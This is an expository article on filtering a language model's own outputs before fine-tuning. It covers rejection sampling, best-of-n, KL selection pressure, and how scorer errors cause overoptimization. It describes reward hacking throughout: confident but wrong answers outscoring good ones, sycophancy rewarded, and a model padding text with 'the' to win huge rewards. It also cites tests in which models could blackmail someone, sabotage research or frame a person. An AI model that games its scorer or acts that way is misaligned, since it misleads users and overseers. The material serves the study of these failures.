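# How strictly to filter a language model's own outputs before training on them

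## How self-generated training data is filtered

Developers turn a large language model into a useful assistant by fine-tuning it, which means training it further on a fairly small set of prompts with good answers. People can write these answers, but that is slow and costs money. The model can also write them itself. It generates several answers to each prompt, an automatic scorer rates them, a filter removes those with low ratings, and the developers fine-tune the model on the rest. This procedure is often called rejection sampling.

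A lax filter lets poor answers into the training data. A strict filter keeps only answers with very high scores, which works well as long as high-scoring answers are good. But scorers sometimes give the highest scores to poor answers.

### From draft to fine-tuning

Suppose a user asks whether it is safe to take ibuprofen with blood pressure tablets. The reference model, which is the model before this round of training, drafts a reply saying that it is. The developers then show the model a written principle, such as that answers about health should not overstate certainty or leave out serious risks, and ask it to criticise its draft against that principle. In its critique, the model notes that ibuprofen can raise blood pressure and that, with some common blood pressure tablets, it can harm the kidneys. The developers next ask the model to rewrite the draft to fix the problem, and the result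 is called a self-revision. Because the model picks its words partly at random, repeating the rewrite gives a different revision each time, and in this example the developers collect four.

The scores below (from 0 to 10) and the marks in the last column are invented. The marks represent a careful pharmacist's verdict.

| Revision | Content | Score | Pharmacist's mark |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Says it depends on the tablets, names both risks, suggests asking a pharmacist about alternatives | 8 | 9 |
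| B | Warns about blood pressure but omits the kidneys | 7 | 7 |
| C | Declines to discuss medicines at all | 4 | 3 |
| D | Five assured, neatly formatted paragraphs stating that ibuprofen is safe with any tablet | 9 | 2 |

The pharmacist's mark represents true quality, meaning what the developers want from a sample. The scorer only estimates this quality. Revision D has the highest score despite having the lowest quality. It is long and sounds confident, and the scorer learned from examples in which long, confident answers were usually better.

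The filter keeps some of the four revisions. The developers pair each kept revision with the user's question, leave out the draft and critique, and fine-tune the model to give the revised answer straight away. Fine-tuning raises the probability of the kept text, word by word. Patel (2025), in *Understanding Reinforcement Learning for Model Training, and future directions with GRAPE*, points out that this treats all kept answers alike and that the model learns nothing from the rejected ones about what was wrong with them. The score therefore affects training only by determining whether a revision is kept, so if D passes, it counts as much as A.

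### Where the practice comes from

*Constitutional AI* (Bai, Kadavath and colleagues, 2022) introduced a method, developed at Anthropic, in which a model critiques and revises its own answers. The researchers wrote 16 principles about harmlessness, and called these and similar instructions a constitution. For each of 182,831 prompts designed to provoke harmful answers, a model wrote an answer, then critiqued and revised it four times. The model's critiques were often inaccurate or overstated, but the revisions were generally less harmful than the first drafts. The researchers fine-tuned on the revisions from all four steps without filtering them by score.

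A separate line of work selects outputs by score. *RAFT* (Dong, Xiong and colleagues, 2023), short for reward-ranked fine-tuning, sampled several answers per prompt, fine-tuned the model on the highest-scoring answer to each, and repeated the process. A few months later, *Reinforced Self-Training (ReST) for Language Modeling* (Gulcehre, Paine and colleagues, 2023) applied a similar loop to machine translation, raising the cut-off score from one pass to the next. It also mentions STaR, a 2022 forerunner that kept a model's worked reasoning only when the final answer was correct.

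Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Claude Why*, describe a training set in which Claude replies to someone with an ethical dilemma, then reviews and rewrites the reply with the relevant part of Anthropic's current constitution in view. They tested the resulting models in fictional scenarios that offered a chance to blackmail someone, sabotage research or frame a person for a crime. Leaving out the rewriting step raised the rate of misconduct nineteenfold, to 19%, so revision can evidently reduce misconduct a great deal before any filter is applied.

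### What does the scoring

Developers use three kinds of scorer, often in combination.

A reward model is a language model altered so that it outputs a single number for a prompt and an answer. It learns from pairs of answers in which a person has marked the better one. If the two answers receive rewards R₁ and R₂, the model's predicted probability that people prefer the first is

1 / (1 + e^−(R₁ − R₂)),

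so that a lead of one point means a 73% chance and a lead of two points 88%. Training adjusts the rewards until the predictions fit the recorded choices as well as possible. A preference model, in the narrow sense, reads both answers and returns the probability directly, but many papers use the two names for the same thing.

A reward model never matches human preferences perfectly. The one Dong and colleagues trained agreed with the human choice in 75.48% of held-out comparisons, so it ranked the rejected answer higher in about one in four. People would probably have disagreed about some of those pairs too. Bai and colleagues warn that preference-model scores become less calibrated at high values, which is the range a strict filter selects from.

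Many of the errors follow a pattern. *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) collects evidence that longer answers are over-represented among the ones people chose, so reward models learn to treat length as a sign of quality. Marking down all long answers can cause other errors. In one experiment the paper cites, two such corrections lowered the scorer's overall accuracy and more than doubled its failures on prompts where people preferred the longer answer. *One Bias After Another* (2026) reports that biases persist even in state-of-the-art reward models. Its tests cover overconfidence and sycophancy, which means agreeing with whatever the user seems to think. Some real scorers have the same weakness as the invented Revision D.

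A judge model is an ordinary language model given written instructions for grading. The pipeline in *FineInstructions* (2026), for instance, uses a small judge model to score pairs of instructions and answers from 1 (irrelevant) to 5 (answers the query without padding) and keeps those that score at least 4. Developers can change a judge's criteria by editing its instructions, whereas a reward model would need new comparisons. Judge models are still biased by surface features of an answer. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025) compared the preferences of automatic scorers with those of people, using pairs of answers altered to bring out one feature, such as length or jargon. Judge models differed most from people on length and vagueness.

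A score can also fail to reflect the written principles it is based on. Gaebler, Isley and colleagues (2026), in *From Constitutions to Control*, turned Claude's constitution into 329 grading items and used 89 of them in their experiments. They had each of three open models grade candidate answers on every item used and also rank the same answers under the constitution's guidance. They then fitted weights to the items so that the weighted sum reproduced the ranking, and fine-tuned on the highest-scoring answer to each prompt. The constitution explicitly discourages sycophancy, yet for Google's Gemma 3 12B the fitted weight on sycophancy was positive, so a more sycophantic answer scored higher, other things equal. For the other two models the weight was near zero or negative. The researchers could see the fault and correct it because their score was a sum of named items. The same fault would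 have been much harder to find in a reward model that outputs only a single number.

The third kind of scorer is a pass/fail checker, usually a simple program that tests, for example, whether a mathematical answer matches the known solution or whether code compiles. Because it works only where such a test exists, developers combine it with other scorers. The pipeline in the *HyperCLOVA X THINK Technical Report* (2025) applies format checks throughout, requires an automatically verifiable answer for reasoning problems, and uses a judge model to assess helpfulness and safety on other material. A checker can also be used to test a judge model's verdicts. In *Stepwise Think-Critique* (2025), a strong language model criticises each step of a solution, a rule-based program checks the final answer, and the researchers discard every example on which the two disagree about that answer.

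A scorer may apply its criterion correctly and still measure too little. Kutasov and colleagues built about 10,000 transcripts of scenarios much like their tests and used a judge model to make sure that the assistant behaved properly in all of them. Training on these transcripts reduced misconduct only from 22% to 15%. Filtering by a preference model's score did even worse, which they attributed to poor calibration in this unusual setting. A filter can only choose among the answers that the reference model happens to write, and changing those answers helped far more. When they instructed the model to reason openly about ethics during generation, removed that instruction before training, and still required good behaviour, misconduct fell to about 3%. The judge had checked what the assistant did, but much of the benefit came from the reasons it gave.

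### Setting the strictness

A threshold filter keeps every sample whose score exceeds a set value. Gulcehre and colleagues write the rule as a function that equals 1 when the reward R(x, y) of answer y to prompt x is greater than a number τ, and 0 otherwise. Raising τ produces data "of increasing quality but of decreasing size", where quality means the reward.

Best-of-n draws n answers to each prompt and keeps the one with the highest score. Top-k of n keeps the k highest. Both compare answers only with other answers to the same prompt, so they are unaffected if the scorer is more generous on some topics than others. A score threshold is affected, and may keep every answer to an easy question and none to a hard one. Best-of-n keeps one answer to every question, even when all n are bad.

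The acceptance rate, the fraction of samples a filter keeps, is a rough measure of strictness that applies to different filters. A lower rate means a stricter filter.

| Filter | Kept | Acceptance rate | Mean score | Mean true quality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | A, B, C, D | 100% | 7.0 | 5.25 |
| Threshold of 6 | A, B, D | 75% | 8.0 | 6.0 |
| Top-2 of 4 | A, D | 50% | 8.5 | 5.5 |
| Best-of-4 | D | 25% | 9.0 | 2.0 |

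The mean score necessarily rises at every step. Quality improves when the threshold removes the useless refusal, then falls, sharply at the end, as the threshold removes the good revisions and keeps D. This single-prompt example exaggerates the effect, since most prompts may have no revision like D. But one such revision among the samples is enough to be selected. If one revision in a hundred is like D and always gets the top score, a batch of four contains at least one about 4% of the time, and a batch of a hundred about 63% of the time.

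### When the score stops tracking quality

The general principle is Goodhart's law, which Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) quote in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* as "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." In mild cases, a stricter filter raises the score by more than it raises quality, but quality still improves. With the threshold of 6 above, for example, the score rose by a full point and quality by three quarters of a point. In severe cases, quality falls while the score keeps rising. This is overoptimization, which Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) describe in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* as an extreme form of Goodhart's law.

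Selection pressure is how strongly a filter selects among a model's answers. Researchers usually measure it as the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the kept samples and the reference model's samples, which expresses how far the filter has moved the probability distribution. To calculate it, they divide each kept answer's probability after filtering by its probability under the reference model, take the natural logarithm of each ratio, and average the logarithms over the kept answers. The result is in units called nats. For example, a filter that keeps exactly the higher-scoring half of a model's answers doubles the probability of each answer it keeps, so the divergence is the logarithm of 2, or 0.69 nats.

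Researchers also need to know the answers' true quality, but collecting enough human ratings to measure it precisely is expensive. Gao and colleagues instead used a gold scorer, a larger reward model that stands in for human judgement. They trained smaller reward models on data labelled by the gold scorer, selected answers by a small model's score, and then checked the gold scores of those answers. In their experiments, the gold score first rose with selection pressure and later fell. Because the gold scorer is itself a reward model, such experiments show how one model's score drifts from another's, but leave open how closely human judgement would follow the same pattern.

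As the filter tightens and the score rises, anyone setting the filter should find out how much of that rise reflects better quality.

Strict filtering can do damage in two ways, which call for different remedies. One is by selecting answers that score well only because of the scorer's errors, as with revision D. Training on such answers teaches the model to produce more of them. Bai and colleagues saw a similar result in a later stage of their work, when they used reinforcement learning to train directly against a preference model's score. Models trained for too long began adding stock phrases such as "you are valid, valued, and cared for" to most of their answers to provocative prompts. The remedy is to use a better scorer or to optimize less strongly against the existing one. More data of the same sort would not have helped Bai and colleagues.

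Even with a flawless scorer, a strict filter also leaves fewer examples, and they tend to resemble one another. *Self-Improving Code Generation via Semantic Entropy and Behavioral Consensus* (2026) describes a filter that removes programming problems on which the model's own solutions diverge too widely. As the researchers tightened the filter, the benefit of training grew at first and then shrank, and they attribute the decline to having less data and less variety in it. *GRAM-R²* (2025) reports a similar peak for a reward model that trains on its own labels. Keeping the 500,000 examples with the most confident labels per round worked better than keeping 300,000 or 700,000. The remedy for lost data is to generate more, preferably from new prompts, which takes more computing time. Patel calculates that generating ten candidates for each of 100,000 prompts takes a million answers to produce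 100,000 training examples.

Either of the two harms could have caused the decline after a peak of this kind, because tightening a threshold changes both how many examples remain and what they are like. A filter that selects for confidence, for instance, might also keep confident mistakes. Holding the number of examples fixed separates the two effects. Kutasov and colleagues did this for some of their comparisons between differently generated training sets. They cut every set to exactly 8,000 transcripts and got similar results, so the differences they had found did not come from the amount of data. Best-of-n also separates the effects, because on a fixed list of prompts it yields one example per prompt, whatever n is. A larger n therefore raises the selection pressure without shrinking the training set, though the examples may still grow more alike.

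## Putting thresholds, top-k and best-of-n on one scale

Keeping the top 10% of a model's answers and keeping the best of every ten both discard nine answers in ten, but the threshold is the stricter filter. A batch of ten has a 35% chance (0.9¹⁰) of containing no answer from the top 10%, and best-of-10 then keeps an answer the threshold would reject. Other batches contain two or more top answers, and best-of-10 discards all but one. Selection pressure reflects this difference, which acceptance rate does not, and can be calculated for both filters with a short formula.

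### The two formulas

Suppose a threshold filter keeps a fraction a of the reference model's answers. It removes the rest and leaves the kept answers in their old proportions, so each kept answer becomes 1/a times as common as before. The logarithm of that ratio is the same for every kept answer, and so is the average:

selection pressure of a threshold = log(1/a).

Keeping the top 10% of outputs gives a KL divergence of 2.30 nats from the unfiltered model, and keeping the top 1% gives 4.61. Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024) prove this in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* for a procedure they call rewind-and-repeat, which generates answers to a prompt until one reaches the threshold. If a fraction a of answers reach the threshold, this takes 1/a attempts on average, so every tenfold increase in the average number of attempts adds 2.30 nats.

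Best-of-n changes the probabilities less evenly. Let an answer's rank u be the fraction of the reference model's answers that score lower. If there are no ties, u is uniformly distributed between 0 and 1. The other n − 1 answers in a batch all score lower than an answer of rank u with probability uⁿ⁻¹. Any of the n answers could be the best, so best-of-n multiplies an answer's probability by n·uⁿ⁻¹. With n = 10, the best answer becomes ten times as common, an answer at the 90th percentile 3.9 times as common, and a median answer about 50 times rarer.

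The selection pressure is the average logarithm of this factor over the winners, which is log n plus (n − 1) times the winners' average log u. That average is the integral of n·uⁿ⁻¹·log u from 0 to 1, or −1/n. Hence

selection pressure of best-of-n = log n − (n − 1)/n.

For best-of-10, this gives 2.30 − 0.90 = 1.40 nats. The subtracted term approaches 1 as n grows, so best-of-n falls about one nat below a threshold with the same acceptance rate.

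Many papers, including the one by Gao and colleagues, treated the best-of-n formula as exact. Beirami and colleagues proved that in general it is only an upper bound. Their example is a model with two equally likely outputs, one of which scores higher. Best-of-n can at most double the better output's probability, however large n is, so the true pressure never exceeds log 2, or 0.69 nats. The formula gives 1.40 nats at n = 10 and keeps growing with n.

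Mroueh (2024), in *Information Theoretic Guarantees For Policy Alignment In Large Language Models*, proved the bound under weaker assumptions and showed that it is exact when every answer has its own score and the scores vary continuously. Text never quite meets these conditions, because a model can write only finitely many answers of limited length, but the error is negligible for long answers. Beirami and colleagues show that the bound is too high by at most 2n(n − 1)δ, where δ is the probability of the most likely answer. If δ is one in a million and n is 16, the error is below 0.0005 nats.

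The error can be large for questions such as "What is the capital of France?", where a model keeps giving the same few answers. Tied scores have a similar effect. If a judge model gives whole marks from 1 to 5, and most batches already contain a 5, drawing more answers hardly changes what the filter keeps. For repeated answers, Beirami and colleagues offer a better estimate, based on the reference model's probability of giving the selected answer. The threshold formula needs no correction as long as a is the fraction the filter actually keeps.

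### What each filter gains

The table shows how much the mean score rises, in standard deviations, if scores follow the same normal distribution for every prompt. The last column shows the largest rise that any method could achieve at the same selection pressure.

| Filter | Acceptance rate | Selection pressure (nats) | Rise in mean score | Largest possible rise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best-of-4 | 25% | 0.64 | 1.029 | 1.13 |
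| Top 4 of 16 | 25% | 0.99 | 1.201 | 1.41 |
| Top 25% | 25% | 1.39 | 1.271 | 1.67 |
| Best-of-10 | 10% | 1.40 | 1.539 | 1.67 |
| Top 10% | 10% | 2.30 | 1.755 | 2.15 |
| Best-of-16 | 6.25% | 1.84 | 1.766 | 1.92 |
| Top 1/16 | 6.25% | 2.77 | 1.968 | 2.35 |
| Best-of-100 | 1% | 3.62 | 2.508 | 2.69 |
| Top 1% | 1% | 4.61 | 2.665 | 3.03 |

The filters in the first three rows all keep a quarter of the answers, but they apply three different pressures. Top-k of n lies between best-of-n and a threshold. If k and n grow in proportion, each batch becomes a better sample of everything the model might write, and its top quarter comes closer to the true top quarter. Switching from best-of-4 to the top 4 of 16 therefore tightens the filter, even though the number of generated answers and the size of the training set stay the same.

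For the same number of generated answers, a threshold raises the score more than best-of-n does. Keeping the top 10% raises it by 1.755 standard deviations, compared with 1.539 for best-of-10. But best-of-n looks better if the limit is on selection pressure instead. Best-of-10 and keeping the top 25% both apply about 1.4 nats of pressure, and the top 25% gains only 1.271 standard deviations. Best-of-10 does need ten generated answers for each one kept, while the top 25% needs four.

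Beirami and colleagues reach the same conclusion without assuming a normal distribution. They use the win rate, the chance that a kept answer outscores a fresh one from the reference model. Without ties, the win rate is n/(n + 1) for best-of-n and 1 − a/2 for a threshold that keeps a fraction a of answers. That gives 91% for best-of-10, 95% for the top 10% and 87.5% for the top 25%.

### Why gains grow like a square root

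Going from best-of-10 to best-of-100 multiplies the selection pressure by 2.6 but the rise in score by only 1.6, roughly the square root of 2.6. High scores quickly become rare on a bell curve. About one answer in 6 scores more than one standard deviation above the mean, one in 44 more than two, and one in 741 more than three.

Sliding the whole curve upwards without changing its shape raises the average of a normally distributed score with the least pressure. Suppose the curve moves up by s standard deviations. At a score of x, also in standard deviations from the old mean, the logarithm of the new probability over the old one is s·x − s²/2. The average x on the new curve is s, so the average logarithm, which is the pressure in nats, is s² − s²/2 = s²/2. Doubling the shift therefore quadruples the pressure. A pressure of K nats can raise the average score by up to √(2K) standard deviations,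 which is the formula behind the last column of the table.

Aouad and colleagues prove that no other method can do better. For normally distributed rewards with standard deviation σ, the rise is at most K/t + tσ²/2 for every positive t. This limit is smallest at t = √(2K)/σ, where it equals σ√(2K). Real filters fall somewhat short of it because they change the curve's shape instead of just sliding it. A threshold, for instance, cuts the curve off at one point.

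Real scores may not be normally distributed, but Mroueh proves the same square-root limit for any score whose extreme values are no more common than a normal distribution's. Mroueh also notes that a better algorithm cannot overcome this limit. If extreme values are more common than that, the limit gains a term proportional to the pressure.

In *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment*, Monteiro Paes, Mackraz and colleagues (2026) derive the exact limit for any distribution of scores and show how to estimate it from the reference model's answers alone. They tested this on summarising Reddit posts and answering harmful prompts safely, with 10,000 answers per prompt. Best-of-n stayed on or near the limit for every n they tried, up to 10,000, while three common training algorithms (PPO, GRPO and DPO) fell well below it. Best-of-n is therefore an efficient way to raise a score, but it would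 be just as efficient if the score were misleading.

### The reward a filter implicitly maximises

Developers who use reinforcement learning often subtract a penalty from the score, so that the model does not drift too far from where it started. In this KL-regularised form, training aims for the highest value of

mean score − α × KL divergence,

where α sets the strength of the penalty. The ideal solution is known: it multiplies each answer's probability under the reference model by exp(score/α), then rescales the results to add up to one.

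A filter similarly multiplies each answer's probability by its chance of getting through, and the results again need rescaling. In *Fine-Tuning Diffusion Models via Intermediate Distribution Shaping*, Anil, Haque and colleagues (2025) set the two expressions equal. The kept samples are then exactly the ideal solution for a different reward, which is α times the logarithm of the chance of acceptance. They call this a reshaped reward, and their general method GRAFT (generalized rejection sampling fine-tuning). They needed the result for diffusion models, which generate images among other things, because the KL divergence is too hard to compute for these models and filtering imposes the KL penalty without calculating it.

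Each filter has its own reshaped reward. Below, F(r) is the fraction of the reference model's answers that score below r (the rank u from earlier), and all rewards are divided by α.

- For a threshold, the reward is 0 above the cut-off and minus infinity below it.
- For the better of two answers, it is log F(r).
- For best-of-n, it is (n − 1) log F(r). The paper prints n in place of n − 1 here, but its general formula gives n − 1.
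- For top-k of n, it is the logarithm of the chance that fewer than k of the other n − 1 answers score higher. That chance is the sum, for j from 0 to k − 1, of C(n − 1, j) · F(r)ⁿ⁻¹⁻ʲ · (1 − F(r))ʲ, where C(n − 1, j) is the number of ways to choose j answers from n − 1.

Best-of-n and top-k depend only on how answers rank. If the top-scoring answer got 90 points instead of 9, reinforcement learning would push the model much harder toward it, but the filter would select the same answers. The reshaped reward also flattens out near the top. Under best-of-10, it rises by 5.3 from the median to the 90th percentile, by 0.86 from the 90th to the 99th, and by only 0.08 from the 99th to the 99.9th.

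The equivalence shows that fine-tuning on filtered samples has a built-in KL penalty, and that a stricter filter acts like a weaker penalty in reinforcement learning. It is not evidence that filtering is a good way to maximise the original score, because any reweighting of answers is optimal for some reward. A developer can get the optimal solution for the original score by randomly accepting each answer with probability exp((r − r_max)/α), where r_max is the highest possible score, but with a weak penalty this rejects nearly everything. The equivalence also describes the kept samples, which a fine-tuned model reproduces only approximately.

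### One pool or many prompts

The comparison so far assumes that every prompt has the same distribution of scores. When the distributions differ, pool-wide selection, which applies one cut-off to the answers to all prompts, can keep different answers from per-prompt selection, such as best-of-n and top-k.

Suppose half the answers in a pool belong to easy prompts and half to hard ones, and that one threshold keeps 18% of the answers to easy prompts and 2% of the answers to hard ones. The overall acceptance rate is 10%, so the total pressure is 2.30 nats. It splits into two parts:

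- Easy prompts now supply 90% of the kept examples instead of 50%. This change in the mix of prompts accounts for 0.37 nats.
- The other 1.93 nats come from selection among answers to the same prompt. The pressure is log(1/0.18), or 1.71 nats, on easy prompts and log(1/0.02), or 3.91 nats, on hard ones, and the average gives easy prompts nine times the weight.

A single figure of 2.30 nats doesn't reflect the loss of hard prompts, which matters for what the model later learns, or how much more strictly the remaining hard answers were selected. Rewind-and-repeat keeps every prompt in the training set even when all prompts share one threshold, but in this example it needs about 50 attempts for each hard prompt and about 6 for each easy one.

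Another reason for caution about pooling is that reward models train only on reward differences between answers to the same prompt. Adding five points to the score of every answer to one prompt would leave all their predictions unchanged, so a 7 on one prompt need not mean the same as a 7 on another. Dong and colleagues therefore ranked answers within each prompt, though they note that pool-wide ranking makes better use of the samples where scores are comparable.

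### What the KL divergence leaves out

Selection pressure doesn't measure whether a filter has improved the answers. If a scorer assigns every possible answer a fixed random number, keeping its top 10% applies 2.30 nats of pressure, the same as with a perfect scorer, but leaves average quality unchanged. Two filters at equal pressure may therefore differ greatly in how much they select for the scorer's errors.

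A small KL divergence doesn't guarantee safety either. Suppose a reference model writes a certain worthless answer once in a million times, and a fault in the scorer puts it 5,000 points above average. A model trained to write it once in a thousand times has a KL divergence of only 0.006 nats from the reference, yet its mean score is about five points higher. Scores are heavy-tailed if extreme values become rarer more slowly than exponentially. In *Catastrophic Goodhart*, Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) prove that with such scores, some model achieves an arbitrarily high mean score at an arbitrarily small KL divergence. The two reward models they examined seemed to be light-tailed, although one gave ambiguous results on random text. Filters are also less exposed to this problem than reinforcement learning, since a filter that keeps 10% of answers can make any one of them at most ten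 times as common.

The KL divergence is least reliable for comparing different methods. Gao and colleagues found that reinforcement learning required a far larger divergence than best-of-n, both to improve answers and to overoptimize. Changes unrelated to the score, such as a shift in a model's favourite phrases, can increase the divergence without making the answers better or worse. A budget in nats set for best-of-n therefore does not carry over to reinforcement learning. Gao and colleagues suggest the smaller reward model's score as another measure, because the two methods looked much more alike when gold scores were plotted against it.

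## When errors in a graded score make strictness backfire

An answer can score well because it is good or because the scorer overrates it, and a filter cannot tell which. A simple model separates the two:

S = V + X.

Here S is an answer's score, V is its true quality, and X is the scorer's error, which is positive when the scorer overrates the answer. Whether a stricter filter improves the quality of the answers it keeps depends on how common large errors are and whether they are more common among bad answers than good ones.

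### Normal errors: a constant discount

Suppose that V and X are independent and that both follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1. An answer with score s and quality v must have an error of s − v. The probability density of that combination is proportional to

exp(−v²/2) · exp(−(s − v)²/2) = exp(−(v − s/2)²) · exp(−s²/4).

For a given s, only the first factor on the right varies, and it is a bell curve centred on v = s/2. The expected quality of an answer is therefore half its score. For other variances, Gao and colleagues derive a formula which, with both means at 0, becomes

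E[V | S] = S · Var(V) / (Var(V) + Var(X)),

where E[V | S] is the average quality of answers with score S.

The scores here have a variance of 2, so best-of-10, which gains 1.539 standard deviations, raises the score by 1.539 × √2 = 2.18. Half of that gain is error, so quality rises by 1.09. Quality still rises every time the filter tightens. Keeping the top 10% raises it by 1.24, and keeping the top 1% raises it by 1.88.

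This scorer gives the better of two answers the higher score 75% of the time, about as often as Dong and colleagues' reward model agreed with people. With a worse scorer, whose error variance is 4, each extra point of score reflects only a fifth of a point of quality on average. Best-of-10 then raises the score by 3.44 but quality by only 0.69, and it takes about 80 candidates per prompt to match the 1.09 gain in quality that the first scorer achieved with ten. As long as the errors are normal and independent of quality, noise increases the number of candidates needed for a given gain, but stricter filtering never lowers average quality.

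The filter uses only the score, so the mean quality of the answers it keeps is the average of E[V | S], the expected quality at each score, over those answers. A stricter filter can therefore lower mean quality only if expected quality falls as the score rises somewhere in the range. *Whether or Where?* (Gui, Shao and colleagues, 2026) proves this for best-of-n. It also shows that the effect of scoring errors among the highest scores depends on n. Errors in the top 1% of scores can affect at most 10% of the winners of best-of-10, but more than 99% of the winners of best-of-500.

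### One exploit in a hundred

Now suppose that 1% of the reference model's answers exploit the scorer and pass any cut-off. The other 99% follow the normal model with both variances equal to 1. The exploiting answers have a quality of −2, two standard deviations below the average of the others.

Place the cut-off z standard deviations above the ordinary answers' mean score, and let p be the fraction of ordinary answers that pass. The acceptance rate is then

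a = 0.01 + 0.99p.

The part of a standard normal curve above z has a mean of φ(z)/p, where φ(z) is the height of the curve at z. Multiplying by √2 converts this into a score, and halving the score gives quality, so the ordinary answers that pass have a mean quality of φ(z)/(p√2). Averaging over everything the filter keeps gives

mean kept quality = (0.99 · φ(z)/√2 − 0.01 · 2) / a = (0.70 · φ(z) − 0.02) / a.

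| Cut-off (z) | Acceptance rate | Exploits among kept answers | Mean quality of kept ordinary answers | Mean quality of all kept answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50.5% | 2% | 0.56 | 0.51 |
| 1 | 17% | 6% | 1.08 | 0.89 |
| 1.25 | 11% | 9% | 1.22 | 0.94 |
| 1.5 | 8% | 13% | 1.37 | 0.93 |
| 2 | 3% | 31% | 1.68 | 0.55 |
| 2.5 | 1.6% | 62% | 2.00 | −0.48 |

In the row for z = 2, a pool of 10,000 answers contains 9,900 ordinary answers and 100 exploits. Of the ordinary answers, 225 pass, with a mean quality of 1.68. All 100 exploits also pass, with a mean quality of −2, so the average quality of the passing answers is (225 × 1.68 − 100 × 2)/325, or 0.55. At z = 2.5, only 61 ordinary answers remain to offset the same 100 exploits.

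The ordinary answers get better in every row, as the normal model predicts. But a higher cut-off can remove only ordinary answers, so the exploits' share keeps growing. Raising the cut-off slightly removes the answers that score just above it, which helps only while those answers are worse than the average kept answer. At z = 1, the answers at the cut-off have a quality of 0.71 and the average is 0.89, so tightening helps. By z = 1.5, quality at the cut-off has risen to 1.06, above the average of 0.93, and tightening lowers the average. Quality at the cut-off equals the average at an acceptance rate of about 10%, where mean quality peaks at 0.945.

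This optimum depends heavily on how common exploits are. If one answer in a thousand were an exploit, the best filter would keep about 1.5% of answers and reach a mean quality of 1.55. Best-of-n also has an optimum. If 1% of answers are exploits, mean quality peaks just under 0.8 at n = 11 and falls to −0.62 by n = 100, when most batches contain an exploit.

Ordinary tests of a scorer could easily miss the problem. Adding the exploits lowers the scorer's accuracy at ranking random pairs of answers from 75% to just 73.6%, because only about 2% of pairs contain an exploit.

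### Heavy-tailed errors

The exploits form a separate group, but a strict filter can also fail when errors come from a single smooth distribution, if extreme errors are common enough. If two answers get the same very high score and one is a point better, the better one needed an error one point smaller. If the smaller error is far more common, the better answer was much more likely to get that score. If both errors are about equally common, the score is almost no evidence of quality.

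| Error distribution | How much commoner an error of 2 is than an error of 3 | How much commoner an error of 9 is than an error of 10 | Mean quality as the filter tightens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal, variance 1 | 12 times | 13,000 times | Rises towards the best possible |
| Laplace, scale 1 | 2.7 times | 2.7 times | Levels off |
| Power law, density proportional to X⁻⁴ | 5.1 times | 1.5 times | Rises, then returns to the unfiltered mean |

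The density of a Laplace distribution shrinks by the same factor with each extra point, so a score of 100 is no more informative than a score of 10. Of the three, only the power law is heavy-tailed.

Gui and colleagues prove the outcomes in the last column, assuming that errors are independent of quality and that quality has an upper and a lower limit. Suppose half the answers are good, with a quality of 1, and half are bad, with a quality of 0. Of the answers that an extremely strict filter keeps, nearly all are good under normal errors, 73% are good under the Laplace errors in the table, and 50% are good under the power law, the same as with no filter.

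Thomas and Kwa (2023) prove two theorems about threshold filters in *Catastrophic Regressional Goodhart*, for the case where quality has no upper limit. Both assume that true quality, V, has a finite mean and is independent of the score's error, X.

- Light tails: if P(X > t + 1)/P(X > t) tends to 0 as t grows, as it does for normal errors, then the mean quality of answers that score above t grows without limit.
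- Heavy tails: the mean quality of answers that score above t returns to the unfiltered mean if X is subexponential and V has a sufficiently lighter tail. Subexponential means, roughly, that when two errors add up to something huge, one of them is almost always responsible. For V's tail to be light enough, tᵏ · P(V > t)/P(X > t) must tend to 0 for some k greater than 1.

Kwa and colleagues call the second outcome catastrophic Goodhart, although the kept answers are only as bad as unfiltered ones. The developers get no benefit from filtering and waste the computing time they spent on it.

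The theorems describe a filter of unlimited strictness, so the practical question is how soon quality begins to decline. Kwa and colleagues simulated best-of-N for N from 1 to 65,536, or up to about 10 nats of selection pressure, with 100 trials per setting. They drew quality from a normal or slightly heavier-tailed distribution, and in most settings its standard deviation was twice that of the error. With normal errors, quality rose throughout. With moderately heavy-tailed errors, quality rose at first, then began to fall around N = 100 to 1,000 in five of six settings. In the sixth, it peaked near the largest N. With errors from a Lévy distribution, whose tail is so heavy that its variance is infinite, quality never rose clearly above its starting point.

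Gui and colleagues ran similar simulations up to n = 512, using Student's t-distributions, whose tails get heavier as the degrees of freedom decrease. With six or fewer degrees of freedom, quality eventually began to fall at every correlation between score and quality that they tried. A higher correlation delayed the fall and made it smaller. With 30 degrees of freedom, quality was still rising at n = 512, although it must eventually fall. A slightly heavy tail may therefore not matter at any strictness that developers can use in practice.

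When errors have a much heavier tail, strictness can backfire even while the filter still keeps a large share of candidates. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (El-Mhamdi and Hoang, 2024) studies power-law errors with quality spread evenly between a minimum and a maximum. It suggests that keeping a smaller fraction of candidates than about √(1/ρ² − 1) can be counterproductive, where ρ is the correlation between score and quality before filtering. A correlation of 0.9 gives a limit of about half the candidates, and 0.99 gives 14%. Keeping only the top 1% would require a correlation of 0.99995. The normal scorer at the start of this section is safe at any strictness with a correlation of only 0.71, so correlation alone is a poor guide to how strict a filter can be.

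The distinction between light and heavy tails also matters in reinforcement learning with a KL penalty. Kwa and colleagues prove that if quality and error are independent and light-tailed, and quality has no upper limit, the quality of the optimal model grows without limit as the penalty weakens. If the error is heavy-tailed, a model can reach an enormous score at a tiny KL divergence but gain almost nothing in quality, because such a small divergence can barely change the average of a light-tailed quality.

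Training may not find these models, but it can. Kwa and colleagues took a reward model's score as true quality, added a heavy-tailed error based on how often the word "the" appeared, and trained a small language model with the total as its reward. The model filled its text with "the" and received rewards above a billion. Because they added the error deliberately, the experiment shows that this failure can happen, but not how often it does.

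### How heavy the tails of real scorers are

The two apparently light-tailed reward models that Kwa and colleagues examined were an OpenAssistant model with 1.4 billion parameters and Starling 7B, both openly available. The researchers had each model score 30,000 sequences of random tokens (words or pieces of words), and had Starling also score 16,000 short texts written by the chat model Llama 2 7B. Only Starling's scores on the random sequences left any doubt about whether the tails were light.

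They then searched directly for token sequences that Starling overrated. The best one scored 2.24, against an average of 0.33 for Llama's own text. Llama was so unlikely to produce it that a model using it 1% of the time would be 13.35 nats from Llama, while that model's mean score would rise by less than 0.03. The search found none of the enormous scores that the heavy-tail theorems rely on.
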